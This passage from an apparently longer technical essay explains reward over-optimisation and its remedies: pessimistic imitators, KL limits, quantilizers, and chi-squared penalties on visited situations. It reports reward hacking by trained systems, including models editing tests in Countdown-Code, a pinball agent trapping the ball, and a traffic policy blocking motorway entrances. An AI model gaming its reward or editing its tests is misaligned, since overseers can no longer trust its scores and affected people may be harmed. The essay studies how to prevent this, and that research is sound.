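The experiment supports the idea that an imitator allows simple behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, but the experiment doesn't test whether the best strategies for real tasks are simple enough to incur only a small regularisation penalty.

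### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with an imitator that is pessimistic about what the human would do. It keeps every explanation of the human's behaviour that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help.

Suppose three explanations remain plausible for a physician seeing a patient:

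| | Order a scan | Send the patient home | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 90% | 10% | – |
| Explanation 2 | 80% | 20% | – |
| Explanation 3 | 70% | 30% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 10% | 20% |

If one of these explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real physician does. The policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the physician, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the physician. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the physician would never take, so the limit prevents the policy from taking it.

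The correct explanation has to remain on the list. The researchers can make this as likely as they want by lowering the weight an explanation needs to stay on it, but a longer list leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time. The probability therefore falls toward zero, but possibly slowly. If it fell as 1/√t, for example, the system would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 decisions.

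The pessimistic imitator makes the penalty stricter in unfamiliar situations, whereas Rudner and colleagues' remedy for robots loosened it. Loosening the penalty makes sense when the main problem is that the robot fails to learn, but if a single unfamiliar action could do serious harm, a stricter penalty is more sensible.

Nobody yet knows how to run the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have not tested it. Comparing several trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method could also prevent a system from using good strategies that no human would think of. A hospital using it would need specialists on call for unusual cases, when a quick answer might matter most.

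### Over-optimisation

Researchers measured the effects of optimising an imperfect reward too strongly before they had much theory about the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges and trained other reward models to predict its preferences. When they optimised language models against these imperfect copies, the gold-standard score rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started.

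For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

gold-standard gain = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large. Since d is the square root of the divergence, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. For example, if the gain peaks at 10 nats, it returns to zero at about 74 nats.

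*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models and models allowed less KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A tight KL limit can therefore encourage a shortcut if the model can take it without moving far from the reference.

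Nobody has a complete formula for predicting the peak, so developers still have to find it by checking outcomes during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a clear law for its effect.

Over-optimisation can occur without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the rise and fall in true quality is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. As N grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be an answer whose score is too high by mistake. The paper proposes hedging, for example by picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked.

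*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this by generating 75 candidate actions at a time with models that control robots from images and instructions. In one setting, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of runs without selection, 48.7% when the top-scoring action was always chosen, and 53.0% with a weaker preference for high scores. The rates of safety violations were 10.3%, 7.8% and 5.2%, respectively. A very weak preference lost most of the benefit, so its strength needs tuning.

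*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that are unlike the model's typical ones, because the reward is least reliable for those answers. This is a practical method similar to the pessimistic imitator, but it lowers the score of an unusual answer rather than asking a human about it.

### When a few huge errors dominate

The damage from a faulty reward depends partly on how large its rare errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are not too rare, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while staying very close to the reference policy, without improving true quality.

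The policy does this by leaving nearly all its outputs alone and occasionally writing one with an enormous error. To raise the average reward by at least 10, it could make rewards of 1,000 or more occur 1% of the time. It could also make rewards of 100,000 or more occur 0.01% of the time. The KL cost depends on how often the reference produces such rewards:

| Change | Cost if rewards above t occur with probability 1/t³ | Cost if they occur with probability e⁻ᵗ |
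|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1,000 or more, 1% of the time | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Rewards of 100,000 or more, 0.01% of the time | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the middle column, larger errors allow the same gain with less KL divergence, which can be made arbitrarily close to zero. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The last column shows a light-tailed distribution, for which the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL divergence also limits the average reward when the distribution is light-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, which has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality indefinitely.

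Tests of two open reward models found rewards that mostly looked light-tailed. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Writing the best example 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

But Gao and colleagues observed a decline in quality with small reward models, which the light-tailed theorem seems to rule out. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the reward model's errors depend on quality. For example, a grader might score excellent and terrible notes accurately but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its scores would be right on average at every level of quality, but the highest would go to mediocre notes with large errors in their favour.

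Limiting the reward removes its heavy tail. Verifiers that return only 0 or 1 already do this, but a bounded reward can still be easy to cheat, as models did in Countdown-Code by editing the tests. A limit can also do harm when rare outcomes matter. If a trading system's capped reward is the same for a large loss and a ruinous one, training doesn't teach the system to distinguish them.

### Quantilizers

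A developer can instead use reward only to rank actions, ignoring its size. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a system, called a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher there. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected reward, keeps the top share q and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability. A q of 100% is plain imitation, and a q close to zero is nearly full optimisation.

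If the system keeps only the top fraction q of actions, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If it keeps the top 1%, a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance can become at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Any expected harm that the reward leaves out can also grow by at most a factor of 100.

A KL limit is far weaker on this point. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 38%, because the limit applies to the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities increase, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest such factor.

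The three notes from the section on penalties show how much a quantilizer's output depends on q. The reference wrote ordinary notes 90% of the time, better notes 9% and an exploit 1%. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% (q = 10%) writes the better note 90% of the time and the exploit 10%, whereas the better note's share never rose above about 19% with a KL penalty of any strength. But a quantilizer that keeps only the top 1% (q = 1%) writes the exploit every time. The exploit has to be rare compared with q, and a developer may not know how rare it is.

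Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If a system chooses only from the top 1% of options at each of three decisions, a disaster can become up to 100³, or one million, times as likely, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. For a language model, the limit would therefore have to apply to whole answers rather than to each token.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the reward can overlook harms but not benefits, and the trusted actions have an average hidden harm of k. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

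average measured reward − k/q.

If k is 0.01, the hidden harm is at most 0.1 when the system keeps the top 10%, but it can reach 1 when the system keeps the top 1%. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the second limit gives no protection.

If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer may avoid actions with large hidden benefits that were offsetting the harms. If the possible hidden harm has a fixed limit, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee. *when to use quantilization*, an essay with the same analysis, adds that a system which maximises reward plus a bonus for resembling the expert tends to settle on a single action. Another weakness of such a bonus, then, is that it doesn't prevent a large hidden harm if that action has one.

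Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three games that Carey adapted for his experiments. The optimisers cheated, for example by trapping a pinball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Compared with plain imitation, keeping the top 1% of human demonstrations worked much better for a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

Pinball was one of them, although it was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the system can sample exactly from the top share, but Carey had to train a network to imitate the best demonstrations, and for pinball the top 10% was only 38 of 380 recordings.

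The trusted distribution must also produce good solutions often enough for a quantilizer to find them. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human does. Its imitation of the human usually fails, so a quantilizer built on that imitation will probably fail too. Sampling from the top 1% makes any outcome, whether a disaster or a success, at most 100 times more likely. If the imitation solves one puzzle in a million, the quantilizer solves at most one in ten thousand.

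### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Small changes to each action can add up to a large change in the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a policy that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so that every dose looks ordinary, while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

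They therefore penalise differences in the situations the policy reaches, instead of only differences in its actions. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged under the policy, minus 1. If the policy always chooses something that the reference does once in 100 times, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the χ² divergence is 99. If the reference does it once in a million times, KL rises only to 13.8 nats, but χ² rises to 999,999. The penalty uses the square root of χ², which is still about 1,000 in the second case.

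Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves whenever the gain in the measured reward exceeds a term based on this penalty. The result requires the two rewards to be correlated under the reference policy, and a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. They also prove that penalising actions alone can't give this guarantee in general.

They tested the methods in simulations where they knew the true reward. Higher numbers are better.

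| Simulation | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy became much worse than the reference. The traffic policy, for instance, raised the average speed by having cars block the motorway entrances. For insulin, the χ² penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions brought no improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty closed only 11% of the gap, so keeping a policy near a poor reference can prevent disaster without making the policy good.

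For a chatbot that gives a single answer, a penalty computed over situations is equivalent to one computed over actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. The true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference, and the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between runs. The choice between situations and actions should matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because their early actions determine what they face later.

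A program can't compute the divergence between situations directly, so the researchers estimated it with a discriminator, whose estimates can be wrong. They also used the true reward, which a developer normally can't see, to choose the best penalty strength for each method. However, penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a developer who has to guess the strength is less likely to choose a harmful one.
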